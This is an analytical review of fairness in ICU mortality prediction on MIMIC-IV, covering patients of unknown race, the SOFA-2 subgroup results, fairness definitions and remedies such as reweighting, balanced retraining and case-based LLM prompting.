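Ellen and colleagues' test of the revised SOFA score provides the best figures on unknown race in MIMIC-IV. The score's developers had checked it on more than 3 million admissions to 1,319 ICUs in nine countries, but hadn't systematically compared demographic groups. They also hadn't used MIMIC-IV, so its Boston data offered an independent test.

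The team kept each person's first ICU stay, which reduced the 94,458 stays in version 3.1 to 65,366 patients. It then removed 1,351 patients (2.1%) because their stay lasted less than six hours or a measurement fell outside plausible limits. Of the remaining 64,015 patients, 4,596 died in the ICU or within six hours of leaving it.

The team fitted a single curve to the whole cohort to turn scores into probabilities, so a group's calibration intercept measures how far its death rate is above or below the rate that curve predicts from its scores.

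| | Patients | ICU deaths | Mortality | Median score | AUROC | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cohort | 64,015 | 4,596 | 7.2% | 4 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| Race unknown | 9,163 | 1,293 | 14.1% | 5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Language unknown | 347 | 80 | 23.1% | 5 | 0.74 | 1.14 |

Patients of unknown race were somewhat sicker on arrival, with a median score one point higher, but that explains only part of their higher mortality. The intercept of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.72) means their odds of death were about 1.9 times the predicted odds (e^0.65 ≈ 1.9). For a patient with a predicted risk of 10%, the true risk was about 17.5%. The score still ranked these patients by risk almost as well as it ranked everyone else.

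The pattern is even stronger for patients whose language is unknown. Their odds of death were about 3.1 times those predicted, though with only 80 deaths the figure could be from 2.4 to 4.1. Among patients with a recorded race, by contrast, mortality was between 5.4% and 6.9% in every group.

Edhi, Haddad and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Unknown Race/Ethnicity on Mortality and Use of Machine Learning*, also found higher mortality among patients of unknown race in MIMIC-III. Of 38,578 patients, 12.56% had no known race, and their hazard of death (the rate of dying at any given moment) over 90 days was 1.20 times that of the others. The ratio rose to 1.38 after adjustment for other variables, so the differences they adjusted for did not explain the excess. The two databases share some patients, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it does show that the problem existed before the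 latest release.

### What exclusion does to the cohort

An analyst who took the SOFA-2 cohort and dropped everyone of unknown race would get this:

| | All patients | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 64,015 | 9,163 | 54,852 |
| ICU deaths | 4,596 | 1,293 | 3,303 |
| Mortality | 7.2% | 14.1% | 6.0% |

The precision of a mortality model depends mainly on the number of deaths, so losing 28% of them widens confidence intervals by about 18% (1/√(3,303/4,596) ≈ 1.18).

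The effect on predicted risk follows from Bayes' rule. Let R be 1 if the patient's race is on record. A model trained only on those patients estimates

odds(Y = 1 | x, R = 1) = odds(Y = 1 | x) · P(R = 1 | Y = 1, x) / P(R = 1 | Y = 0, x).

The final fraction is the rate at which staff recorded race for patients who died, divided by the rate for patients who survived with the same x. Ignoring x, staff recorded race for 71.9% of those who died and 86.8% of those who survived, so the fraction is 0.83 and the odds of death are 17% lower in the reduced cohort than in the full one.

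Exclusion harms the predictions unless the fraction is 1 for every x, that is, unless missing race is unrelated to death among patients with the same features. It can do harm even if few patients are missing race, or if those patients resemble the others in age and sex. If they are sicker, excluding them does no harm as long as the features capture how much sicker they are.

The SOFA-2 score alone clearly doesn't capture the excess. A model with age, diagnosis and dozens of first-day measurements might do better, though Edhi's adjusted ratio is a reason to doubt it. The SOFA-2 results can't show how much of the excess would remain under such a model.

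Excluding these patients usually doesn't appear to harm a study's model, because the study removes them from the test set too and the model still looks well calibrated. The errors appear when a hospital uses the model for everyone. If an analyst refitted the SOFA-2 probabilities without the patients of unknown race, the predicted probability of death would be lower for every score, and the calibration intercept for those patients would rise from 0.65 to roughly 0.8. Their odds of death would then be more than twice the predicted odds.

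### Why race goes unrecorded

Ellen and colleagues suggest that race is sometimes missing because the patient was too ill for staff to complete the paperwork, and that it may be missing more often for vulnerable groups. A patient can also arrive from another hospital already sedated and on a ventilator, with no relatives present to answer. Some people decline to give their race, and sometimes staff don't ask.

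The labels give a rough idea of how common each reason is. Brown BCBI counted 13,018 hospital patients of unknown race. Of these, 998 (about 8%) had declined to answer, and staff had entered "unable to obtain" for 2,468. The other 9,552 were recorded only as "unknown", which could cover any reason.

Severe illness seems to be an important part of why race is unknown for some patients. Race is unknown for 5.8% of all hospital patients but for 14.3% of the ICU patients in the SOFA-2 cohort. Since the 5.8% includes ICU patients, the share among people who never needed intensive care must be much lower, very roughly 2.5%.

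Only 347 people in the SOFA-2 cohort had no recorded language, so at least 8,816 of the 9,163 patients of unknown race (96%) had one. This complicates the explanation that they were too ill to state their race, since someone still learned or assumed their language. English may be the default entry in the hospital's software, in which case the field reveals little. Or it may be that staff need to know a patient's language to provide treatment and can manage without knowing their race.

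An analyst can test some of these ideas with the admissions table, which records transfers from another hospital, and the bedside tables, which show who was on a ventilator in the first hour. If most patients of unknown race are ventilated transfers, features for transfer and ventilation should explain much of their extra mortality. Illness is a weaker explanation if these patients are spread evenly across all kinds of admission.

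### The case for leaving these patients out

Researchers have a good argument for excluding patients of unknown race. If a model misses more deaths among these patients than among others, nobody can tell which racial groups are affected, because the patients may be of every race in unknown proportions. A hospital could not act on this finding as it could on a low sensitivity for Asian patients, for example.

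In *MedEqualizer*, a study of synthetic patient records, Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed MIMIC-III patients whose race was blank or "Unable to Obtain" because those entries gave too little information for a fairness analysis.

But this argument applies only to the comparison between groups. It doesn't justify removing the same patients from the training data or from the overall AUROC and calibration, none of which requires knowing anyone's race.

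*MedEqualizer* describes excluding patients whose race is unknown, but lists 15.22% of its final cohort as "Unknown". Salarian and colleagues' code probably removed the two values they name and kept a third, the label UNKNOWN. The filter can't have removed many people, because the shares of Black and Asian patients (7.64% and 2.37%) are the same in the paper's description of the full database and in the final cohort. In MIMIC-IV, a filter for unknown race has to name all three labels, and one line of code can count the labels afterwards to check that none remain.

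### Unknown patients inside "Other"

Some studies neither exclude patients whose race is unknown nor give them a separate group, which usually means they were counted as "Other". This can happen unintentionally, because code that groups race often checks whether the label starts with WHITE, BLACK, HISPANIC or ASIAN and assigns everything else to "Other". UNKNOWN, UNABLE TO OBTAIN and PATIENT DECLINED TO ANSWER are then in the same group as PORTUGUESE and SOUTH AMERICAN.

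In the SOFA-2 cohort, "Other" had 2,471 patients and a mortality of 6.2%, about the same as for White patients. Adding patients of unknown race would increase the group to 11,634 and its mortality to 12.4%, and 79% of the group would then be of unknown race.

The MIMIC-IV study by Noman and colleagues may be an example. They use five groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic/Latino, Other and White) and don't explain how they classified patients of unknown race or whether they excluded them. Among the 4,400 test stays, 116 of the 666 patients in "Other" died (17.4%), compared with 304 of the 2,997 White patients (10.1%).

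| Group | Share of cohort | Mortality | Relative to White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen: Other | 3.9% | 6.2% | 1.0 |
| Ellen: Unknown | 14.3% | 14.1% | 2.3 |
| Ellen: Other and Unknown merged | 18.2% | 12.4% | 2.1 |
| Noman: Other | 15.1% | 17.4% | 1.7 |

The two studies use different cohorts, so the last column gives a fairer comparison than the mortality figures. Noman's "Other" group is about four times as large as Ellen's and has a much higher relative mortality, so it looks far more like the merged group.

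That is strong circumstantial evidence but not proof, and only the preprocessing code can settle the question. Noman's team built on the software described in *An Extensive Data Processing Pipeline for MIMIC-IV* (Gupta, Gallamoza and colleagues, 2022). Its fairness table lists "Unknown" and "Unable to obtain" separately from "Other", so if these categories were merged, it probably happened in a later step. The line to check is the one that maps the original labels to the five groups, especially its default case.

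Merging patients of unknown race into "Other" can hide a large difference between the two groups. The same fairness table covers a model that predicts death outside the ICU for patients with chronic kidney disease. The model predicted death for 0.3% of patients in "Other", 1.0% of White patients and 5.3% of patients of unknown race.

Merging patients of unknown race into "Other" can also make a model seem less accurate for small minorities, such as American Indians, than it is. Noman and colleagues report that their model wrongly flagged 28% of the survivors in "Other" and 21% of the White survivors. If most patients in "Other" are of unknown race, the gap may come from very ill patients of any background rather than from those minorities.

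Insurance categories can be misleading in a similar way. Noman's study has only three (Medicaid, Medicare and Other), so "Other" presumably includes privately insured patients, who are one of the largest groups in the hospital.

Readers without access to the code can use the size of the "Other" group to judge whether it includes patients whose race is unknown. In a general ICU cohort from MIMIC-IV, "Other" should make up about 4% of patients. If it makes up 15% or more and its mortality is well above average, it almost certainly includes them.

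### Keeping the patients in the study

The simplest remedy is to keep patients of unknown race in the training set and in all overall results, and to leave them out only when comparing recorded groups. The model then learns from all 4,596 deaths, and no one has to guess a patient's race. The paper should state that the comparison between groups still applies only to patients with a recorded race.

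It takes no extra work to also report patients of unknown race as a separate group. A hospital that will use the model for these patients needs to know how well it is calibrated for them, even if they don't form a community. Ellen's team found the largest calibration error of any of its race categories in this group, and would have missed it without a separate row. The result applies only to patients whose race the hospital didn't record, and those patients may be quite different at a hospital that handles admissions differently.

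### Filling in the missing labels

Because staff record race at every admission, a patient whose race is unknown at one admission may have a label at another. That label is better than a statistical guess because it was recorded for the same patient. If the labels from the other admissions differ, the analyst needs a fixed rule, such as taking the most frequent one.

Later admissions cause a problem, though, because only survivors have them. Take 1,000 invented patients of unknown race, 140 of whom die. Suppose another admission provides a label for 30% of the survivors but for only 10% of those who died:

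| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label found elsewhere | 272 | 14 | 5.1% |
| Still unknown | 728 | 126 | 17.3% |

Patients whose race is unknown in one admission but recorded in another look much healthier than those whose race is never recorded, mainly because they lived long enough to come back. Adding them to the recorded groups would lower those groups' mortality and make the remaining unknown patients look even sicker. Using only earlier admissions to fill in race avoids this, but recovers it for fewer patients. It is also the only acceptable method if race is a model input, since later records aren't available on the first day.

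Doctors' notes are another possible source, though the yield may be low. *Contextualized race and ethnicity annotations for clinical text from MIMIC-III* (2024) provides 17,281 sentences from the notes of 12,000 patients, with labels for any mention of race or ethnicity, so that researchers can train programs to find such mentions. Edhi and colleagues used the language model Llama 3 to search the discharge notes of their patients whose race was unknown. It identified a race for only 10% of them, and was right in nearly 80% of those cases.

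That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because 77% of patients with a recorded race in the SOFA-2 cohort are White. If the unknown patients had a similar mix, a program that always answered "White" would be right almost as often, but it would never identify a patient of another race.

Statistical imputation estimates race from the rest of the record, such as language, insurance and laboratory values. Even multiple imputation assumes that, among patients who match on everything else, those with unknown race have the same racial mix as those with recorded race. If people from one group are more likely to decline the question, or less likely to have a relative present who can answer it, the assumption fails, and researchers cannot detect this from the data.

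Imputing race incorrectly also makes groups look more alike. Suppose the model catches 80% of deaths among White patients and 70% among Black patients. If one in five of the deaths assigned to the Black group were actually of White patients, the measured sensitivity for that group will be 72%, and the gap will shrink from 10 percentage points to 8. Imputation is therefore reasonable as an extra analysis, but it provides only weak evidence that a model is fair.

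### How much the missing labels could change

Best-case and worst-case bounds avoid guessing patients' unknown race by calculating the result under the most extreme possibilities. In the SOFA-2 cohort, recorded mortality is 6.0% for both Black patients (349 of 5,833) and White patients (2,544 of 42,338). Of the 9,163 patients of unknown race, 1,293 died and 7,870 survived.

Mortality among Black patients would be lowest if all the unknown survivors were Black and none of the unknown deaths were:

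349 / (5,833 + 7,870) = 2.5%.

It would be highest in the opposite case:

(349 + 1,293) / (5,833 + 1,293) = 23.0%.

A range of 2.5% to 23.0% for Black mortality is correct but too wide to be useful. It narrows if we assume that the unknown patients have the same racial mix as the others, which would make about 10.6% of them, or 974 people, Black. Black mortality would then be 5.1% if none of the 974 died and 19.4% if all of them did.

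Neither extreme is believable, so it is more informative to work out how unusual the missing patients would have to be to change the conclusion. If the 974 Black patients of unknown race died at the same 14.1% rate as the rest of the unknown group, about 137 of them would have died. The groups would still look equal, with mortality of about 7.1% for Black patients and 7.2% for White patients.

If about 200 of the 974 died (20.5%) and the remaining deaths were spread evenly over the other patients of unknown race, mortality would be 8.1% for Black patients and 7.1% for White patients. About 63 deaths among patients whose race was not recorded would therefore be enough to turn equal mortality into a gap of one percentage point.

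## Measuring and narrowing performance gaps between patient groups

Fairness tests compare a model's errors between patient groups, because a difference in mortality alone doesn't show that the model is unfair. Patients over 75 die more often in intensive care than patients aged 30, and a good model will predict that. The results of these tests depend heavily on which errors the analyst counts, and many groups in MIMIC-IV have too few deaths for a firm conclusion.

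### How to compare groups

The analyst should choose the groups before seeing any results, because with enough groups, some will differ by chance. MIMIC-IV supports comparisons by age, sex, race, language and insurance. Counting each group's deaths in the test data at this point is also useful, since sensitivity depends only on the patients who died. A group of 100 patients with 5 deaths provides only 5 cases for measuring sensitivity.

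Which error matters most depends on how a hospital uses the model. If the model warns staff about patients in danger, a missed death is the worst error. If the hospital uses it to ration ventilators in a crisis, patients with a high predicted risk could lose treatment, so false alarms do the most harm. If the model is used to compare ICUs, calibration matters most.

For uses that need a threshold, the analyst sets it on separate patients before the test and applies the same one to every group.

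Each group then has a table row listing its number of patients and deaths, AUROC, calibration intercept and slope, sensitivity and false-positive rate, with confidence intervals. No single measure can replace the others. For example, a group's AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients within that group, so it would stay the same if the model doubled the predicted odds of death for everyone in the group.

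The difference in performance between two groups needs its own confidence interval. Ellen and colleagues resampled their patients 1,000 times and used the spread of the results to calculate a 95% interval for each difference in AUROC. Checking whether the two groups' separate intervals overlap is a cruder test, because the intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant.

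### Three definitions of fairness

Most fairness studies use one or more of these definitions:

- **Demographic parity** (or statistical parity) holds if the model flags the same share of patients in every group.
- **Equal opportunity** holds if sensitivity is the same in every group.
- **Equalized odds** holds if both sensitivity and the false-positive rate are the same in every group.

Demographic parity is a poor goal for mortality models. In the SOFA-2 cohort, 4.1% of patients aged 18 to 44 died in the ICU, compared with 10.1% of those aged 75 and over. A model that flagged equal shares of both groups would have to raise false alarms for younger patients or miss deaths among older ones. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) also rejected demographic parity because groups in their data differed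 markedly in how often they needed hospital admission.

Equalized odds is more attractive, but it generally conflicts with calibration when death rates differ. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 40% or 5%, is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 1,000, and flags everyone at 40%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 40% risk | 100 | 300 |
| Patients at 5% risk | 900 | 700 |
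| Deaths | 85 | 155 |
| Deaths flagged | 40 | 120 |
| Sensitivity | 47% | 77% |
| Survivors flagged | 60 | 180 |
| False-positive rate | 6.6% | 21.3% |

The model's predicted probabilities are correct for every patient, but it misses more than half of the deaths in group A and raises three times as many false alarms in group B as in group A. Both differences arise because a larger share of group B's patients are at high risk.

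The link between these quantities is

F = S · p/(1 − p) · (1 − v)/v,

where F is the false-positive rate, S the sensitivity, p the group's mortality and v the share of flagged patients who die. Here v is 40% in both groups. If S were also equal, F would have to differ because p does. With many risk levels, v can vary between groups even in a calibrated model, so the error rates might match at one threshold by luck. They can't match at every threshold unless the death rates are equal or the model never makes a mistake.

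Forcing the error rates to match would mean more false alarms in group A or more missed deaths in group B. To raise group A's sensitivity to 77%, the model would have to flag about 516 of its patients at 5% risk to catch 26 more deaths, and the group's false-positive rate would rise to 60%. Lowering group B's sensitivity to 47% would also close the gap, but the model would miss 47 more deaths in that group.

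Lett and colleagues call the calibration goal sufficiency and the equal-error goal separation. Calibration within each group is usually the better starting point for a mortality model, because a predicted risk of 20% then corresponds to about 20% mortality in every group. The analyst can then report each group's error rates at the chosen threshold and judge whether the worst is acceptable.

### SOFA-2 in the recorded groups

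The SOFA-2 validation measured AUROC and calibration in each group but set no threshold, so it reports no sensitivities or false-positive rates. A positive calibration intercept means more patients in a group died than the shared curve predicted.

| Group | ICU deaths | AUROC (95% interval) | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18–44 | 346 | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) | −0.44 |
| Age 45–64 | 1,198 | 0.80 (0.79–0.82) | −0.31 |
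| Age 65–74 | 1,019 | 0.75 (0.74–0.77) | −0.08 |
| Age 75 and over | 2,033 | 0.72 (0.70–0.73) | 0.39 |
| Men | 2,523 | 0.77 (0.76–0.78) | −0.09 |
| Women | 2,073 | 0.77 (0.76–0.78) | 0.12 |
| White | 2,544 | 0.77 (0.76–0.78) | −0.18 |
| Black | 349 | 0.79 (0.77–0.82) | −0.10 |
| Hispanic | 124 | 0.76 (0.72–0.81) | −0.26 |
| Asian | 133 | 0.74 (0.69–0.78) | 0.03 |
| English-speaking | 4,102 | 0.77 (0.76–0.77) | −0.01 |
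| Other language | 414 | 0.73 (0.70–0.76) | 0.00 |
| Private insurance | 856 | 0.81 (0.79–0.82) | −0.42 |
| Medicaid | 559 | 0.82 (0.80–0.84) | −0.23 |
| Medicare | 2,859 | 0.73 (0.72–0.74) | 0.16 |
| Other insurance | 322 | 0.78 (0.75–0.80) | 0.55 |

AUROC differs most between age groups. The observed odds of death were about 1.5 times the predicted odds for patients aged 75 and over, and about 0.64 times the predicted odds for patients under 45. SOFA-2 does not use age, so a model that includes it should remove much of this calibration error.

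Such a model may still be poor at ranking the oldest patients. SOFA-2 measures sudden organ failure, but older patients also die from long-term illness or after a decision to stop life support. Ellen and colleagues mention an earlier study in which adding a measure of frailty to the original SOFA score brought no meaningful improvement among older patients.

Each group's intercept is an average across scores, so it doesn't show which scores have the most error. At a SOFA-2 score of 10, 19.3% of the youngest group and 24.5% of the oldest died, an odds ratio of about 1.4, whereas the difference between the two groups' intercepts implies a ratio of about 2.3. Most of the age gap must therefore come from lower scores, which are also far more common.

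The score had the same AUROC for men and women, but at the same score, women's odds of death were about 23% higher than men's (e^0.21 ≈ 1.23). AUROC alone would not have shown this difference.

Ellen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in AUROC between White patients and any other recorded racial group. For Asian patients, however, the interval for the difference runs from −0.08 to 0.01, so a substantial gap remains possible. Most of these groups have negative intercepts because patients of unknown race die so often that they pull the shared curve upwards, which makes it overpredict for nearly everyone else. It is therefore more useful to compare the recorded groups with each other, and their intercepts are fairly close together.

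The AUROC for patients whose main language isn't English was 0.04 lower (interval 0.01 to 0.07). The difference is probably real, but smaller than the 0.05 that Ellen's team treated as potentially important to patients. The coma scale is worth checking as a possible cause, since part of it tests speech.

The low AUROC for Medicare probably reflects age as well, because the programme mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Comparing insurance groups within each age band would test this. Age is a less obvious explanation for the high intercept for patients with "other" insurance, whose odds of death were about 1.7 times those predicted.

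### Earlier results on severity scores and neural networks

Concern about severity scores grew during the Covid-19 pandemic, when several US states had guidelines for using SOFA to decide who should get a ventilator. Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, tested two other scores for bias. They applied APACHE IVa to 122,919 ICU admissions in eICU. They applied OASIS, a simpler score with ten variables, to about 43,800 admissions in MIMIC-III. The outcome was death in hospital.

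| | Asian | White | Hispanic | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE IVa: AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| APACHE IVa: observed/predicted deaths | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| OASIS: AUROC | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| OASIS: observed/predicted deaths | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Both scores overpredicted deaths in every group, but most for Black and Hispanic patients, while the AUROCs showed no such pattern. SOFA gave similar results in MIMIC-III. Among patients with SOFA scores from 8 to 11, 24.4% of Black patients died, compared with 28.5% of White patients. In eICU, the rates were 26.4% and 27.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

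Age may explain part of the SOFA result, because the Black and Hispanic patients were younger and SOFA does not include age. APACHE IVa and OASIS both include it, so age is a weaker explanation for their results.

Sarkar and colleagues excluded patients of unknown ethnicity and thought it extremely unlikely that ethnicity was missing systematically. Later studies found high mortality among patients of unknown race, which makes that assumption hard to defend. If many of those patients were Black or Hispanic, the true overprediction for these groups would be smaller than the table shows.

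The SOFA-2 figures don't show the same pattern for Black patients, whose intercept is slightly above that of White patients. But the score, the years and the outcome all differ, so this doesn't refute the older finding. A hospital that still uses APACHE IVa or OASIS should check how the score performs on its own patients.

Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, audited a well-known benchmark machine-learning model trained on MIMIC data and reported fairness concerns for Black and publicly insured ICU patients.

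The first fairness study on MIMIC-IV, *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2022), reached a milder conclusion. It was released in 2021 as *MIMIC-IF* and published in a journal a year later. The team trained five neural networks on 43,005 stays and compared AUROCs by ethnicity, sex, age, marital status and insurance. The largest gap between groups was 0.08. Groups with higher mortality tended to have lower AUROCs (correlation −0.92), which fits the age pattern in SOFA-2.

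The 2021 abstract called the models "generally fair", while the 2022 abstract reported unfairness. The AUROC results are the same in both versions, but the later abstract puts more emphasis on unequal ventilator use and on how much the models relied on race in different groups.

Meng and colleagues chose AUROC partly because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but that also means it can't show whether a hospital would miss more deaths in one group than in another. They dropped patients with unclear attributes to "remove uncertainty", which excluded patients of unknown race from the comparison. They also used billing diagnoses as features, so part of the models' high AUROCs (0.90 to 0.96) may come from information that staff wouldn't have on the first day.

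### Thirty subgroups and five deaths

A model can perform well on average for Black patients and for women but still perform poorly for Black women. Noman and colleagues tested for this by combining five ethnic groups, two sexes and three types of insurance into 30 subgroups. They trained an LSTM, a neural network that processes measurements in time order, on 17,883 stays with 2,152 deaths and tested it on 4,400 stays with 494 deaths. They flagged every patient with a predicted risk of at least 50%.

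For Black patients as a whole, sensitivity was 0.805, or 33 of 41 deaths. The subgroups looked very different. (The results below are for the model after a retraining step meant to make it fairer, and the intervals are 95% Wilson intervals.)

| Subgroup | Stays | Deaths | Deaths flagged | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women, Medicare | 113 | 18 | 17 | 0.944 (0.74–0.99) | 0.116 |
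| Black women, other insurance | 106 | 5 | 2 | 0.400 (0.12–0.77) | 0.188 |
| Black men, Medicare | 81 | 11 | 8 | 0.727 (0.43–0.90) | 0.200 |
| White women, other insurance | 543 | 41 | 28 | 0.683 (0.53–0.80) | 0.153 |
| White men, Medicare | 797 | 101 | 79 | 0.782 (0.69–0.85) | 0.230 |

The 0.400 for Black women with other insurance rests on five deaths. The simplest interval for a proportion would run from −0.03 to 0.83, and a negative sensitivity is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

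(p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p̂ = 0.4, n = 5 and z = 1.96, the interval is (0.784 ± 0.576)/1.768, or about 0.12 to 0.77. The model might flag as few as one in eight of the patients who die in this subgroup, or as many as three in four. If it had flagged one more of the five patients, the estimate would have been 0.6.

Even if the subgroup's true sensitivity were 0.805, the model would flag two or fewer of its five deaths about 5% of the time, so one such result among 30 subgroups is not surprising. In the two other subgroups with exactly five deaths (Hispanic women with other insurance and White women with Medicaid), the model flagged all five, but five deaths are also too few to conclude that it works perfectly for them.

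The interval supports collecting more data on Black women with other insurance, but it doesn't show that the model fails them or that it works as well for them as for other Black patients.

Measuring a sensitivity of about 0.8 to within ±0.1 requires roughly 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2/0.1² ≈ 61 deaths, or about 1,300 patients in this subgroup, where 4.7% died. Cross-validation on the study's 22,283 stays would supply about five times as many deaths for testing, but only about 25 of them would be in this subgroup.

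The median number of deaths across the 30 subgroups was five. Sensitivity is calculated from deaths, so it is less reliable here than the false-positive rate, which is calculated from survivors. The false-positive rate was 0.230 for White men with Medicare and 0.153 for White women with other insurance. Both subgroups had hundreds of survivors, so that gap is hard to attribute to chance, although their sensitivities could be the same.

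The ethnic group "Other", which probably includes patients of unknown race, shows the conflict between fairness criteria in real data. It had the highest mortality of the groups with many deaths. The model flagged at least 109 of the 116 patients in this group who died (94%), compared with 75% of White patients who died, but it also wrongly flagged a larger share of survivors in "Other" than of White survivors. Which group was worse off therefore depends on whether missed deaths or false alarms matter more.

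The subgroups weren't based on age, although age produced the largest gap in the SOFA-2 validation. Some of the differences between insurance types may be due to age.

### Reweighting and balanced retraining

A remedy can close a performance gap by improving the model's predictions for the group with more errors or by making them worse for the other groups. The gap can shrink by the same amount either way, so a useful report gives each group's error rate before and after the remedy.

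Noman and colleagues tried reweighting, which makes some training patients count for more than others. Accuracy and AUROC stayed high, and the gap in false-positive rates closed because the rate fell close to zero in every group. But it fell because the model rarely predicted death, so the model also missed most deaths. Median sensitivity in the ethnic groups dropped to between about 0.15 and 0.45, compared with 0.70 to 0.96 for the original model and the other remedies.

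Much of this may be an effect of the 50% threshold. The reweighted model's AUROC stayed high, so it still ranked patients well, and a lower threshold would have caught many of the deaths it missed. The retrained model in the same study had the opposite problem, overestimating risk among the White patients it flagged. It gave each of them a risk of at least 50%, but only 29% died (about 227 deaths and 555 survivors). A fairer experiment would set each version's threshold so that all versions flag the same share of patients.

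The study's main remedy was balanced retraining. The team first trained the network on all the training stays and then froze everything except its final part. They trained a new final part on an equal number of stays drawn from each of the 30 subgroups, matching the size of the smallest subgroup.

This discards most of the data. The smallest subgroup had nine stays in the test set. If the training set had a similar mix, its smallest subgroup had about 37 stays, and a balanced set would have roughly 1,100. The new final part has almost 200,000 adjustable weights, so it could easily overfit to so few patients.

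| Insurance | False-positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Medicaid | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Other | 0.23 | 0.18 |

All three groups had fewer false alarms after retraining, and Medicare patients, who had the most to begin with, had the largest drop. Their sensitivity stayed at around 0.8 or higher.

The balancing may not have caused the benefit. Raising the original model's threshold would also have reduced false alarms in every group, especially where they were most common. The ratio between the Medicare and Medicaid rates fell only from 1.35 to 1.28. Comparing the two versions at equal overall sensitivity would separate the effect of balancing from that of a stricter threshold.

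The paper gives no figures for the 30 subgroups from before the retraining, so readers can't tell whether the model's performance improved or worsened for Black women with other insurance, for example. The cohort's 22,283 stays are also fewer than a third of the 73,181 in MIMIC-IV version 2.2, and the paper doesn't explain which stays the preprocessing removed. The benefit may not extend to the excluded patients.

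### Showing a language model its past errors

Some models can't be retrained, and a hospital that uses a large language model may be able to change only the prompt. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025) tested prompt changes with Qwen3-32B, an open model, on first-day data from MIMIC-IV.

The method starts with a collection of about 400 mistakes the model made on training patients, with roughly two false alarms for every missed death. For each new patient, a program searches these mistakes for patients of similar age, sex and race, and picks the one with the most similar measurements. The prompt then includes the earlier patient's data and true outcome. For about 30% of new patients, the program finds no close match, and the model gets an ordinary prompt.

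The AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.873, about the same as the 0.866 of an XGBoost model trained on the same patients. Telling the model to ignore age, sex and ethnicity instead lowered the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.791 and widened the gap in missed deaths between Black and White patients.

With past errors in the prompt, the gaps between men and women and between Black and White patients almost vanished. The shares of deaths that the model missed show how:

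| Group | Ordinary prompt | With a past error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30.6% | 25.9% | −4.7 points |
| Women | 22.3% | 25.6% | +3.3 |
| White | 25.1% | 25.3% | +0.2 |
| Black | 19.3% | 24.8% | +5.5 |
| Asian | 24.3% | 22.2% | −2.1 |
| Other race | 33.6% | 27.5% | −6.1 |
| Age 18–59 | 14.3% | 17.0% | +2.7 |
| Age 60 and over | 32.3% | 29.6% | −2.7 |

The gap between Black and White patients closed only because the model missed more deaths among Black patients, and its performance for White patients did not improve. If Black patients in the test set died at the overall rate of 14.5%, the model missed about 17 more of their deaths.

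The sex gap closed because the model got better for men and worse for women. The clearest success is the "Other race" group, which had the most missed deaths of any racial group and the largest improvement. The gap between Asian and White patients widened, but only because the model got better for Asian patients. If we looked only at the size of each gap, we would count the change for Black patients as an improvement and the change for Asian patients as a setback.

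One of the paper's examples suggests how the harm could arise. With a past error in the prompt, the model lowered a 57-year-old Asian man's predicted risk from 55% to 45%, explaining that it tended to overestimate risk for non-White patients. The method is meant to make the model rely less on race, but here the model adjusted for race. If applied widely, this adjustment would increase missed deaths among the patients whose predicted risk it lowers.

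The paper's figures also conflict. Zhang and colleagues report an overall sensitivity of 0.850 for the new prompt, meaning the model missed 15% of deaths. But they also report that it missed 25.9% of deaths among men and 25.6% among women, and the overall miss rate must lie between those two. If the group figures are right, overall sensitivity was about 0.74, barely above the 0.725 of the ordinary prompt. The paper also gives no false-positive rates by group, so readers can't check whether the model satisfies equalized odds.

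The cohort raises further doubts. Zhang's team kept 45,153 first-time ICU patients who stayed in hospital for more than 24 hours, and dropped those with too many missing values. These rules exclude many early deaths, as well as patients for whom doctors ordered few tests. The "Other" racial group makes up 29% of the cohort, so it very likely includes patients of unknown race, who may account for the group's large gain.

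The paper's count of 7,043 Black patients is harder to explain, because Ellen and colleagues found only 5,833 among 64,015 patients, nearly everyone in the database with an ICU stay. Unless the two teams interpreted the race field very differently, there is an error in the grouping. The comparison between Black and White patients is one of the paper's main results and should be checked against the code before anyone relies on it.

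### Helping the worst-served group directly

An analyst can train a model to reduce errors in the worst-served group, without rewarding equality itself, so that gaps aren't closed by making predictions worse for other groups. Lett and colleagues did this for a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. Their method lowers the highest miss rate among groups defined by both race and sex, while maintaining overall accuracy so that the model can't flag everyone.

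On 160,016 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV, the average miss rate across these subgroups fell from 14.2% to 12.5%, and the AUROC stayed at 0.85. When the method protected race and sex separately instead of in combination, the miss rate fell only to 13.2%.

The team also tested a way to correct poor calibration, which adjusts the predictions until predicted and observed rates agree to within one percentage point in every subgroup and risk band, except very small ones. The average calibration error across subgroups fell from 0.083 to 0.065.

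Both methods could work for mortality, but they would have less data to learn from, because only about one ICU patient in ten dies, while 29.5% of visits in Lett's data led to admission. The study's five racial groups account for all 160,016 visits, so it tested neither method on patients whose race was unknown.

Another approach is to add synthetic patient records to the training data. In *Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence*, Theodorou, Danek and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to generate records for under-represented groups and outcomes, which they added to data from MIMIC-IV and eICU. They report better results for every subgroup and smaller gaps between subgroups.

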